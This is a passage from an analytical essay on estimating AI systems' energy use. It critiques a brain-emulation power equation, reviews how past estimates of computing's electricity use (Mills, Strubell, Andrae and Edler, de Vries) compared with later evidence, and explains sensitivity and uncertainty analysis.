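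A test on a desktop computer is less relevant to data centres but much easier to interpret, because the model and the machine are both known. Adolf reports Apple's measurements of a model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits on a Mac with an M5 Ultra chip. The computer must read 54 GB of weights for each token, and its memory can supply 1.2 × 10^12 bytes a second, so it can't exceed 22 tokens a second. Apple measured 19.7. At a peak power of about 300 W, that is at most 15 J per token. Dividing the FLOP per token by the running example's sustained efficiency would have given 0.12 J. The error is so large because the computer serves one person, so the energy for reading the weights isn't divided among several users' tokens.

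### Have existing systems already disproved the Erasi figures?

In Stiefel and Coggan's optimistic case, a machine that surpasses a single person needs 9.7 × 10^14 W, or 2.3 × 10^14 W with the arithmetic corrected. Even the lower figure is twelve times humanity's average rate of energy use from all sources, so the estimate is wrong if any existing machine counts as more intelligent than a person.

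In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that specialists had failed to prove for decades. An upper limit on the power each proof took is enough to test the corrected figure. Epoch AI estimated that all the world's AI chips drew 30 GW at the end of 2025. Even if that has since tripled to 90 GW, and one proof used every chip, the power would be about 2,600 times lower than the corrected figure. Stiefel and Coggan's thousandfold allowance for a more efficient emulation would reduce the corrected figure to 230 GW, which is still more than all those chips could draw. Training also takes far less power than the corrected figure, since even a run that uses 1,500 GWh over 90 days draws only 700 MW.

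The claim that a machine needs 10^14 or 10^15 W to outdo a person is therefore false for research mathematics. Stiefel and Coggan can reply that mathematics isn't the kind of intelligence they meant, since they count written text, like chess, as a limited domain, and a proof is written text. They could add that a proof is easy to check, so a machine can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the good one, which isn't possible when running a company or raising a child.

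The charge of narrowness is fair against a chess program that beats the world champion but can't do anything else. It is much weaker against language models, which can also write software, translate and answer questions about law. Excluding written text also removes most of science, law and programming from consideration. Science is part of Stiefel and Coggan's case for matching all of humanity, so it is odd to exclude the form in which scientists record most of their results.

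The definition leaves two ways to read the claim. It could mean that no machine will outperform people at some set of tasks without an enormous amount of power. This is testable, and it is false for any tasks at which a machine on ordinary power already outperforms people. Or the claim could be about computation, since Stiefel and Coggan assume that equal intelligence requires equal computation. On this reading, a machine that uses modest power must have done less computing than a brain, so it is less intelligent by definition, whatever it can do. The claim then can't be refuted by evidence of what machines can do, or used to predict what they will be able to do.

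Stiefel and Coggan could make the claim about ability testable again by naming the tasks in advance. They might say, for example, that no machine drawing less than 1 TW will run a laboratory for a year, including the physical work, better than a good scientist. A machine that did so would prove them wrong, but if none did, that would support them only weakly, since the obstacle might be software or robotics instead of energy.

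### The computation an unbuilt system needs

The energy a machine uses to do a task is an upper limit on the energy the task requires, but there is no such limit for tasks that no machine does yet. The measurements of chips, models and prompts test predictions of the energy needed for a known amount of work, while the training figures test only predictions of the chip-hours. Neither can show how much computation a future system will need.

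For the running example, the tests suggest that 4.4 J per token is about right for a well-run service with short prompts, and perhaps several times too low for a less busy service or for agents with long histories. The tests don't show whether a model with 10^12 active parameters can do the required work. If the work needed 10^13 active parameters, the formulas would be just as accurate, but at the same efficiency the fleet would draw 4.4 GW instead of 440 MW.

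## How have earlier estimates of computing's energy use turned out?

People have been estimating the energy use of computers for decades, with equations much like the ones above, and we can now compare many of those estimates with later evidence. Some were nearly a hundred times too high, and others were too low, including one by researchers who had just corrected other people's overestimates.

### Mills and the internet, 1999

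In 1999 the energy analyst Mark Mills published a report called *The Internet Begins with Coal*. According to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used*, Mills and his co-author Peter Huber claimed that the internet used 8 per cent of American electricity in 1998 and would use half of it by 2008. Mills got the 1998 figure by listing types of equipment and adding up their consumption:

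energy per year = sum of (number of machines × power of each × hours of use per year)

In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) checked the inputs to a 295 TWh estimate of computing's energy use one at a time and reduced the total to 36 TWh, about an eighth as much.

| Equipment | Mills, TWh | Koomey and colleagues, TWh | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 250 kW each becomes 19.2 kW |
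| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | 4 million at 1.5 kW becomes 0.8 million at 0.3 kW |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | 500 kW each becomes a figure per minute of calls |
| PCs in offices and homes | 75 | 12.2 | 1,000 W becomes 200 W, for fewer hours |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | 1 kW becomes 0.3 kW for large ones and 0.05 kW for small ones |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 1,500 kWh per machine becomes 300 kWh |

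The largest error was in the estimate for mainframes. Mills took the number of mainframes from an industry count that included any computer costing more than $350,000. But he assumed each one used 125 kW, plus another 125 kW for cooling, which was close to the power of one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. A typical new IBM mainframe drew about 3 kW, and Koomey and colleagues reached 19.2 kW only by adding generous allowances for attached equipment and cooling.

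Mills also counted web sites as if each had its own server, although one server can host dozens. A PC and monitor together drew only about 130 W, but he assumed 1,000 W per PC to include a share of the network. Hayes, in *The Computer and the Dynamo*, points out that four-fifths of the power attributed to PCs was for equipment that Mills never identified.

Mills's estimates were too high in every category, by factors of 3 to 25, so his errors didn't partly cancel out as random ones would have. RMI notes that he wrote the report for a group funded by the coal industry, but RMI isn't neutral either, since its own Amory Lovins argued against Mills.

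The forecast was even less accurate than the estimate for 1998. The internet was supposed to use half of American electricity by 2008, but *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data centres' share at 4.7 per cent in 2024. That figure excludes home computers and telephone networks, but they use too little electricity to make up the difference.

Adding up the energy use of equipment can work well when the inputs are good. In 1995, Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used the same kind of equation to forecast the electricity use of commercial office equipment in 2000. The laboratory's page *Energy End-Use Forecasting* reports that the later count came within 15 per cent of the forecast, and that the difference arose because more people than expected left their machines on at night. The forecast was for only five years ahead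 and covered equipment that people could count and meter.

### Strubell and the search for a better transformer, 2019

In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from a Google project that used a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a model and keeps the best. Their answer was the equivalent of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put it at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Most of them worked at Google and could look up how the search had actually run. Their equation for energy is

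energy = hours × number of processors × average power per processor × PUE

The search used 200 chips for 6.8 days at an average of 208 W each, including their share of the servers' power. With a PUE of 1.10, that comes to 7.5 MWh. At the average emissions rate of American electricity, the estimate of 284 tonnes corresponds to about 660 MWh, so the energy figure was too high by about the same factor as the emissions figure.

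Most of the error came from misunderstanding the size of the job. To save time, Google's researchers had run the search on a small test task and scaled up only the winning designs. Their paper didn't make this obvious, and Strubell and colleagues assumed that every trial was full size, which made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of 4.7 came from assuming average hardware and an average data centre instead of Google's. The difference in PUE, 1.58 against 1.10, explains a factor of 1.4 of that.

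Google had an interest in a low estimate, but Patterson and colleagues published their inputs, so anyone can redo the multiplication. Outsiders couldn't have found the mistake without those inputs.

Journalists then added to the error by reporting the search's emissions as those of training one model. Developers run a search like this once and reuse the resulting design. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the improved design saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions when Google trained a single chatbot, about 15 times the search's own emissions.

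Strubell's estimate of 660 MWh was mistaken, but real training runs soon exceeded it. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh in 2020, nearly twice as much. Despite the error, someone who had read the estimate as a warning about where training was heading would have been right within a year.

### Andrae, Masanet and the flat decade

In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected the electricity use of data centres to 2030. They started from a known year and extrapolated:

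future energy = present energy × growth in data traffic × change in energy per unit of traffic

Their highest scenario was 8,253 TWh in 2030. That is 17 times the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

The projection's weakest input was its assumption about efficiency. Mytton and Ashtine (2022) reviewed the projection and many others in *Sources of data center energy estimates*. They found that Andrae and Edler had capped efficiency improvements at 5 per cent a year from 2022 because they expected progress in chips to slow, but Mytton and Ashtine could find no explanation for that figure.

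Eric Masanet and colleagues tested the general approach in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). They estimated how many servers, drives and network devices existed and how much power each drew, instead of extrapolating from traffic. Koomey, a co-author, summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). From 2010 to 2018, the number of compute instances (virtual machines, several of which can share one server) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, while electricity use rose 6 per cent, from 194 to 205 TWh.

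Energy per compute instance therefore fell by about 20 per cent a year. Over eight years, it would drop by five-sixths at that rate but by only a third at 5 per cent a year, so the cap alone makes a projection from 2022 to 2030 four times higher. Andrae and Edler were right that chips would improve more slowly, and NVIDIA's have improved by only about 12 per cent a year at 16 bits since 2022. But much of the saving in the 2010s came from moving work out of half-idle company server rooms into large cloud data centres, which a forecast about chips would miss.

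The link between traffic and energy use was also doubtful. When people began working from home in 2020, network traffic jumped, but data from operators such as Telefónica show no corresponding jump in their networks' energy use.

The projection spread anyway. Mytton and Ashtine traced its growth scenarios back to a 2013 paper and found them again in a 2019 report by the Shift Project, a French think tank. Many newspapers quoted that report. In *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton complains that people were still citing the bad numbers as the 2015 paper approached 600 citations.

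Masanet's group then underestimated future use. They projected that the world's data centres would use about 210 TWh in 2023 if existing trends continued. In *How much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton collects figures showing that American data centres alone used 176 TWh that year, which would have left 34 TWh for the rest of the world. The IEA estimated that data centres worldwide had already used 240 to 340 TWh in 2022, and that they used 415 TWh in 2024.

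Electricity use by American data centres was stable at around 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and began to rise in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. AI hardware accounts for a lot of the growth since then. Smith and colleagues estimate that nearly all the servers in American data centres in 2018 were conventional. By 2024, 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers had AI chips, which draw far more power. The savings from closing inefficient server rooms were probably also running out, since a company can only move its work to the cloud once.

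Patterson and colleagues were similarly optimistic in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). They forecast emissions, which cleaner electricity can reduce even when energy consumption rises. But Epoch AI reports that the power required to train frontier models was still doubling every year as of 2025.

### Where 258 estimates got their numbers

Mytton and Ashtine reviewed 258 estimates of data-centre energy use from 46 publications between 2007 and 2021, and sorted the methods into three groups. Bottom-up estimates multiply the number of machines by the power each draws, as Mills and Masanet did. Top-down estimates start from measured totals, such as electricity bills or national statistics, and only one publication used this method. Extrapolations apply a growth rate to someone else's estimate, as Andrae and Edler did.

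They then traced the inputs to their sources, making 676 links between publications and the data they relied on. They couldn't find about a fifth of the sources, because 11 per cent had dead web links and the publications cited another 10 per cent too vaguely. Only 31 per cent of the sources were peer-reviewed. Many publications also shared the same commercial data, and 43 per cent of them cited the market research firm IDC. Two estimates may therefore agree because they use the same count of servers.

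The spread grows quickly with distance. The table leaves out five estimates above 2,000 TWh.

| Year estimated | Lowest, TWh | Median, TWh | Highest, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 189 | 197.5 | 273 |
| 2020 | 196 | 299 | 1,200 |
| 2030 | 146 | 848 | 1,929 |

The median estimate for 2030 is close to the 950 TWh that the IEA now projects, but this is probably luck. All of these estimates came out before ChatGPT, and most of the long-range ones were extrapolations of the kind that failed in the 2010s.

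### De Vries and the AI servers

In 2023 Alex de Vries, whose estimate of 3 Wh per chatbot prompt came up earlier, also forecast the electricity use of AI servers worldwide. De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, took an analyst's forecast that NVIDIA could be shipping 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027 and multiplied it by the power of one server:

1.5 million × 6.5 to 10.2 kW × 8,760 hours = 85 to 134 TWh per year

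The consultancy Gartner estimates that AI servers use 95 TWh in 2025 and expects them to use 258 TWh in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. By these figures, consumption reached de Vries's range for 2027 two years early, and that range is two to three times too low.

De Vries acknowledged that servers don't run at full power all the time and that he had left out cooling. These simplifications have opposite effects, so if servers average 65 per cent of their maximum power and cooling adds 20 per cent, his estimate falls by only 22 per cent. A bigger problem is that he counted only one year's shipments, which Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* puts at 1.5 million servers. This leaves out servers sold in earlier years that will still be running in 2027, and AI chips from companies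 other than NVIDIA.

People still disagree about energy use in 2025. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, projected about 38 TWh for that year, for generative AI alone. Figures for earlier years keep changing too. Smith and colleagues revised the estimate of American data centres' 2024 energy use to 192 TWh, the low end of their laboratory's earlier range, mainly because the reported figures for AI chip shipments in 2023 and 2024 had been lowered.

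De Vries, now writing as de Vries-Gao, tried a different method in *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly all advanced AI chips go through one packaging process at TSMC, so de Vries-Gao estimated how many silicon wafers TSMC packaged and how many chips fit on each.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Rated power of NVIDIA and AMD chips made in 2023 and 2024 | 3.8 GW |
| Add other companies, in proportion to their share of TSMC's capacity | 6.7 GW |
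| Add the rest of each server (79 per cent) | 12.0 GW |
| Assume 65 per cent of maximum power and a PUE of 1.2 | 9.4 GW |

TSMC planned to double its capacity again in 2025, which would bring the total to 23 GW by the end of that year. Epoch AI's total for the same date is 30 GW, but that assumes full load (2.5 times the chips' rated power), while de Vries-Gao's 23 GW assumes average use (about 1.4 times). Dividing each total by its multiplier gives 12 GW of chips for Epoch AI and 16.5 GW for de Vries-Gao, so on a like-for-like basis his forecast was nearly 40 per cent too high. He had warned that production problems with a new version of the packaging process might slow the expansion.

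The 2023 paper also considered what would happen if Google added a ChatGPT-style answer to every search. Using analysts' estimates of the servers required, de Vries got 23 to 29 TWh a year. The IEA now says that simple AI text queries could replace all conventional internet searches, not just Google's, for less than 4 TWh.

De Vries called this a worst case and thought it unlikely, partly because the servers would cost Google about $100 billion and could wipe out the profit from its search business. The estimate of energy per search was far too high, but money was less of an obstacle than he expected. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025.

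### When computing gets cheaper, people use more of it

The search figure was too high and the server figure too low because efficiency and demand both grew faster than de Vries assumed. Greater efficiency also raises demand, because tasks that use less energy are cheaper and people run more of them. Economists call this extra use a rebound. If halving the energy per task more than doubles the number of tasks, total consumption rises, which is known as Jevons' paradox after the economist who described it in 1865. De Vries warned about this in 2023 and suggested that the AI boom might be an example.

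According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but demand has grown so strongly that AI-focused data centres still used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures described the same kind of work, the amount of work would have grown at least fifteenfold, yet the major providers reported only three times as many active users. The difference is partly because people have moved to video, reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. AI data centres also use electricity to train models, which the per-task figure doesn't cover.

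Not all of this growth is rebound, because better models would have attracted more users even at the old prices. We can't tell from the totals how much of the increase came from better quality and how much from lower cost.

### Which of these mistakes can affect a hypothetical system?

The estimate for Google searches multiplied an old efficiency figure by a newer volume of work. The running example could go wrong in the same way. Its figure of 4.4 J per token describes chips that are already being replaced, so 440 MW is probably too high for a fleet that starts running in 2031. Stating the year of the hardware solves most of this problem.

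Scaling up from one unusual case is riskier for a hypothetical system than for an existing one. Mills assumed that thousands of ordinary mainframes each used as much power as a supercomputer, and people who knew what ordinary mainframes used could see that he was wrong. The Erasi equation similarly uses one very detailed simulation of mouse cortex to estimate the power needed for every brain, but there is no ordinary superintelligence to compare the result with. The best available check is to repeat the calculation from an unrelated starting point, such as a simpler simulation or a language model, and see whether the answer is similar.

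The designer of a hypothetical system specifies its volume of computation, such as a million copies at 100 tokens a second, so an estimate has to extrapolate only the efficiency of future chips. That trend can still be extended too far. Krauss, for example, assumed that efficiency would double every three years for more than a century. Over twenty years, assuming an improvement of 34 per cent a year instead of 12 reduces the running example's power by a factor of 36.

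Rebound doesn't affect the power of a system whose size is fixed. With chips ten times as efficient, a million copies would draw 44 MW. But their owner might then run ten million copies and still use 440 MW, so the equation can't be used to forecast how much electricity such systems will consume in total.

Correcting Mills's and Strubell's estimates depended on having data from the actual systems. Koomey's group could meter an office printer, and Google could look up how many chips its search had used. A first-principles estimate for a system that nobody has built can just as easily be wrong by a factor of 8 or 88, and the error may go unnoticed until somebody builds it.

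## Which uncertain inputs decide the answer?

We can't measure whether the running example's fleet would draw 440 MW, but we can estimate how wrong that figure might be and how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. The first task is called uncertainty analysis and the second is called sensitivity analysis. Modellers often confuse the two, according to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017).

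### Elasticities

An input's elasticity is the percentage change in the answer when that input rises by 1 per cent. Running 1 per cent more copies takes 1 per cent more power, so the number of copies has an elasticity of +1. Raising sustained efficiency by 1 per cent lowers the power by about 1 per cent, so its elasticity is about −1.

| Input | Power to run the fleet | Energy to train the model |
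|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | +1 | 0 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | +1 | 0 |
| Active parameters | +1 | +2 |
| Training tokens per parameter | 0 | +1 |
| Sustained efficiency | −1 | −1 |

The elasticity of +2 for training energy is based on the assumption that training data grow in proportion to the model. Doubling the model's size would then double the fleet's power, from 440 to 880 MW, but quadruple the training energy, from 74 to nearly 300 GWh. If the training data did not grow, the elasticity would be +1.

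When an equation adds several terms, the elasticity of the total depends on the relative size of each term. In the running example, inference has used as much energy as training after about a week. At that point, a model 1 per cent larger would have used 1.5 per cent more energy in total, halfway between the elasticities for training (2) and inference (1). After a year, training accounts for only 2 per cent of the total and the elasticity is 1.02.

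Similarly, the importance of the energy needed to read a byte from memory depends on how many requests share each read. On an A100 serving one request at a time, reading the weights takes 99 per cent of the energy counted for each token, so the elasticity is 0.99. When 512 requests share each read, it falls to 0.13. Applying the elasticity for a busy data centre to a desktop computer would therefore give the wrong idea about what limits the desktop.

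### From elasticity to importance

An input's importance is its elasticity times its uncertainty, so we can't rank inputs by elasticity alone. The number of copies and a data centre's PUE both have an elasticity of +1. But PUE is usually between about 1.1 and 1.4, which can change the answer by only 27 per cent, while a guess about how many copies the world will want could easily be wrong by a factor of 30.

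We specified the running example as a million copies of a model with 10^12 active parameters, but someone who starts from the work to be done has to estimate both numbers. Suppose that 440 MW is only the median estimate for a system that can do some large body of work, and that the inputs have the spreads in the table below. A spread is the standard deviation of an input's base-10 logarithm, so a spread of 1.0 means there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of the best guess, in either direction. The spreads are illustrative but roughly in line with the ranges discussed earlier. The table separates the building's overheads from the rest of sustained efficiency.

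| Input | Spread | As a factor | Spread squared | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 1.5 | 32 | 2.25 | 67% |
| Computation per copy | 1.0 | 10 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Efficiency of the computing equipment | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 | 3% |
| Overheads | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.0025 | Under 1% |
| Power | 1.83 | 67 | 3.34 | 100% |

The last row comes from a simple rule. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and when independent quantities are added, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add too. Therefore

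(spread of the answer)² = sum of (elasticity × spread of each input)²

All the elasticities here are +1 or −1, so their squares are 1 and don't change any input's contribution to the variance. In a calculation of training energy, model size would have an elasticity of +2, which would make its contribution four times larger.

The total spread is less than the sum of the four spreads because independent errors often partly cancel. If every input were wrong by one standard deviation in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of about 700, but that is unlikely. There is a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 6.5 MW and 30 GW, and a 90 per cent chance that it is between 0.4 MW and 450 GW. These odds assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

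Variance is the square of the spread, so the largest uncertainty dominates. The spread for the number of copies is five times the spread for efficiency, so it contributes 25 times as much variance. Efficiency is the input that engineers know how to measure, but learning it exactly would reduce the overall spread only from a factor of 67 to a factor of 64. Learning the number of copies would reduce it to a factor of 11.

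The ranking of inputs depends on which ones we hold fixed. For the running example as we first specified it, only efficiency and overheads are uncertain. Efficiency then accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, and the 90 per cent range shrinks to between 140 MW and 1.4 GW.

Which input matters most also depends on how the estimator arrives at each one. If the computation per copy came from Carlsmith's probabilities for a neuron-by-neuron model of the brain, its spread would be nearly 3 instead of 1. It would then account for about four-fifths of the variance, and the number of copies for only a fifth.

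*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing within one model. It estimates that specialised text-to-video services use 724 GWh in 2026. Counts or published figures for several of the biggest services narrowed the estimated number of videos to between 6.2 and 9.5 billion. Of the nine inputs compared, PUE had the largest effect on the electricity estimate.

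Their results for 2030 depend mainly on demand and video quality. If the number, resolution and length of videos stay at their 2026 levels, consumption falls to about 440 GWh. In their main scenario, where all three grow, it reaches 53,611 GWh, over a hundred times as much. The number of videos grows 12.8-fold in that scenario, and the energy per video rises almost ninefold because it increases nearly in proportion to the square of video quality.

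Other long-range forecasts also depend more on how much work AI does than on the efficiency of the buildings that house it. In *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (2026), one scenario's estimate of world AI electricity use in 2030 rises from 27.6 to 530.4 TWh when one scaling factor is raised from 20 to 100 and another from 5 to 20. Raising PUE from 1.1 to 1.6 has a smaller effect. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), which is mostly about measuring hardware, calls inference demand a major uncertainty in long-term models.

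### Why the mean is 7,000 times the median

With all four inputs uncertain, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the fleet needs more than 100 GW, which the median of 440 MW alone would not show. That threshold is 227 times the median, or 2.36 powers of ten above it. One standard deviation is 1.83 powers of ten, so 100 GW is 1.29 standard deviations above the median, and a bell curve has about a tenth of its area beyond that point.

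The mean is even further from the median. For a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve,

mean ÷ median = e^((spread × ln 10)² ÷ 2)

With a spread of 1.83, the mean is about 7,000 times the median, or about 3 TW, which is two and a half times American generating capacity. But the fleet has less than a 2 per cent chance of needing that much. The mean is so high because an outcome can fall at most 440 MW below the median but can exceed it by thousands of gigawatts.

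Half of this mean comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about 1 in 78,000, in which the fleet would need more than 2 × 10^16 W. That is over a thousand times humanity's present energy use, so nobody would build such a fleet. The mean therefore depends mostly on the shape we assumed for the extreme end of the curve, which we know nothing about. The median and a range are a better summary for this kind of estimate.

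However, the mean is the right figure for estimating the total energy used by many different requests. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled how much electricity universities use through chatbots and AI agents. Their median request takes 0.297 Wh, but the mean is 0.797 Wh because a few requests need long reasoning. Multiplying the median by the number of requests gives a third of their estimated total for present use, and 14.5 per cent in a scenario for 2030 with many more agents.

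The difference is that all of the university's requests really happen, including those that use the most energy, whereas only one of the possible values for the fleet's power will be correct. Garland and Heneghan also point out that random variation between requests averages out over millions of requests, but uncertainty about the model or hardware doesn't. In the running example, it hardly matters if some copies are doing harder work than others at any moment, but if we have overestimated the chips' efficiency, the error applies to all million copies.

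### The Erasi equation with other inputs

The Erasi equation is easier to re-run if we write it with the computation per brain and the efficiency of the hardware:

power = (FLOP/s per brain ÷ FLOP per joule) × G × s

Dividing Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s by the running example's 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule gives 2.2 kW for each brain-equivalent. The table makes one change at a time and keeps the margin of superiority, s, at 3.

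| Change | Matching 8 × 10^9 brains | Matching one brain |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 7.8 × 10^24 W | 9.7 × 10^14 W |
| Correct the arithmetic | 1.9 × 10^24 W | 2.3 × 10^14 W |
| Use 10^15 FLOP/s per brain | 4.4 × 10^15 W | 560 kW |
| Use 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule | 5 × 10^13 W | 7 kW |

The estimated power a machine needs to surpass all of humanity falls by a factor of 1.5 × 10^11 but is still almost three times the world's present energy use. A machine that surpasses one person needs only 7 kW, about as much as six American households use.

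Of the two new inputs, the figure for the brain's computation lowers the answer by a factor of 420 million, and newer hardware lowers it by a factor of 83. The choice of G matters more than either, because matching one brain instead of eight billion divides the answer by 8 × 10^9. On a logarithmic scale, G accounts for 47 per cent of the fall from 7.8 × 10^24 W to 7 kW, the brain's computation for 41 per cent, hardware for 9 per cent and the arithmetic for 3 per cent.

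These comparisons have to use ratios or logarithms. If we subtracted watts instead, whichever change we made first would seem to explain nearly all of the reduction. For example, changing the hardware first would remove 99 per cent of the original watts, leaving at most 1 per cent for the other changes to remove.

Stiefel and Coggan would reject 10^15 FLOP/s as far too low. But estimates of the power needed to match one brain vary enormously. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), a study of AI for space probes, puts it between 10 and 10^11 W. The 2.2 kW figure is inside that range, while the Blue Brain simulation's 78 TW is nearly 800 times the upper end.

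### The Drake equation and best guesses

Stiefel and Coggan liken their equation to the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors. The comparison is apt, but it weakens their conclusion. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that people have misused the Drake equation by giving each factor a single best guess, which makes the product look far more certain than it is.

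"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1. The product of the nine guesses is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. If the one-in-a-billion chance were exactly right, the probability of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10^-44.

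Sandberg and colleagues then drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the nine values and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of the trials. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but the median was only about 9, because one or two very small factors can make the product tiny. Multiplying best guesses gives a reasonable average here but badly misrepresents the chance of an unusually low result.

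"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts ranges based on a reading of the science into the real Drake equation and gets a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from how often life begins, which the paper gives a spread of 50 powers of ten. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic estimate in the literature, there was a 41 per cent chance that the expected number was below one. The result does not depend entirely on that wide spread, since drawing each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates still gave a 30 per cent chance.

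We can do the same with the Erasi equation. Suppose the computation needed per brain is anywhere from 10^13 to 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s, G is anywhere from 1 to 8 × 10^9, and every power of ten within these ranges is equally likely. With s at 3 and the running example's efficiency, the machine has about a 50 per cent chance of needing less than 1.2 TW, the American generating capacity that Stiefel and Coggan use for comparison. If the computation is at most 1,000 times below the Blue Brain figure, the saving they allow for emulation, the chance is still about 12 per cent.

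These percentages aren't forecasts, because they assume that every power of ten is equally likely. But Stiefel and Coggan would have to rule out most of the lower part of both ranges to defend their claim that any reasonable assumptions give an answer far above a large country's power use. Their main calculation uses the highest value in each range.

### Inputs that depend on each other

Adding variances works only for independent inputs. When two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the variance of the answer gains an extra term:

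2 × correlation × (elasticity × spread of one input) × (elasticity × spread of the other)

The correlation runs from −1 to +1. In the running example, the correlation between the computation per copy and the number of copies could be negative if a bigger model finishes the same work with fewer copies. It could be positive if a rich company builds a bigger model and also runs more copies of it.

| Correlation between copies and computation per copy | Spread as a factor | Chance of needing more than 100 GW |
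|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 23 | 4% |
| 0 | 67 | 10% |
| +0.5 | 160 | 14% |

The median is 440 MW in every row, so an estimator who reports only the median can ignore correlations, but one who cares about extreme cases needs to account for them.

Garland and Heneghan's results for universities show how low an estimate can be when it ignores such a link. In their 2030 scenario, multiplying the number of calls to the model by the mean energy per call gives only 39 per cent of the total, even though the mean is normally the right figure to use. The number of calls and the energy per call rise together because agents make many of the additional calls, and these use more energy to process retrieved documents and the results of earlier steps.

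Inputs can also become linked when we assume something about the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that if an AGI needs 1,000 times less computation than their figure for the brain, chips must become about 100 times cheaper and more energy-efficient by 2043 for the AGI to match human costs. If it needs 10,000 times less, a tenfold improvement is enough. Even if progress in software and chips is unrelated in general, among futures with cheap AGI, larger savings in computation tend to go with smaller improvements in chips, because either can make up for a lack of the other.

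Evidence about the total has a similar effect. Suppose an outsider with the four spreads in the table learns only that the fleet draws 44 MW instead of 440. The outsider should adjust each estimate in proportion to its share of the variance. The estimate for copies falls by a factor of 4.7, the estimate for computation per copy falls by a factor of 2, and the estimate for efficiency rises by only 6 per cent. Similarly, the lack of any sign of other civilisations lowers Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of how often life begins far more than their estimate of how long civilisations last.

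### Changing one input at a time

Many researchers test a model by changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their best guesses. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42 per cent of the sensitivity analyses used this method. They consider it inadequate unless the model is linear, meaning that each input always has the same effect, whatever the values of the others.

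Their main argument is geometric, and an earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, proves it. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube with the best guesses at the centre, changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. Every point tested therefore lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 per cent of the equivalent cube.

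For a plain product, this method still ranks the inputs correctly, because the logarithm of a product is linear. But it gives a poor idea of the total uncertainty. If we raise each of the running example's inputs in turn by one standard deviation (or lower it, for efficiency), we get 14 GW for copies, 4.4 GW for computation per copy, 0.9 GW for efficiency and 0.5 GW for overheads. Changing all four together gives more than 300 GW, but an analyst who saw only the four separate results might conclude that the fleet couldn't need 100 GW.

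The ranking can also be wrong when an equation adds terms. Doubling the energy needed to read a byte from memory nearly doubles the energy per token when an A100 serves one request at a time, but adds only 13 per cent when 512 requests share each read. An analyst who tested only the 512-request case would conclude that this input hardly matters. The effect of one input here depends on the value of another, which is called an interaction. Garland and Heneghan ranked their inputs with the one-at-a-time method, which they acknowledge leaves out interactions.

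### Monte Carlo and Sobol indices

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids these problems by varying all the inputs at once. It draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely each answer is, and the method works for sums, thresholds and correlated inputs as well as products. Coignion and colleagues used 10,000 draws, which is plenty for estimating a median or a 90 per cent range. It is too few for estimating the mean in the running example, because half of that mean comes from very rare outcomes that about seven in eight simulations of that size would miss.

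Sobol indices then divide the uncertainty among the inputs. An input's first-order index is the fraction of the answer's variance that we would expect to remove by learning that input's true value. Its total-order index also includes its interactions with other inputs, as *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains. The logarithm of power in the running example has no interactions, so both indices equal the shares already calculated, which are 67, 30, 3 and under 1 per cent.

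If we calculate the indices for the power in watts instead, the results look completely different.

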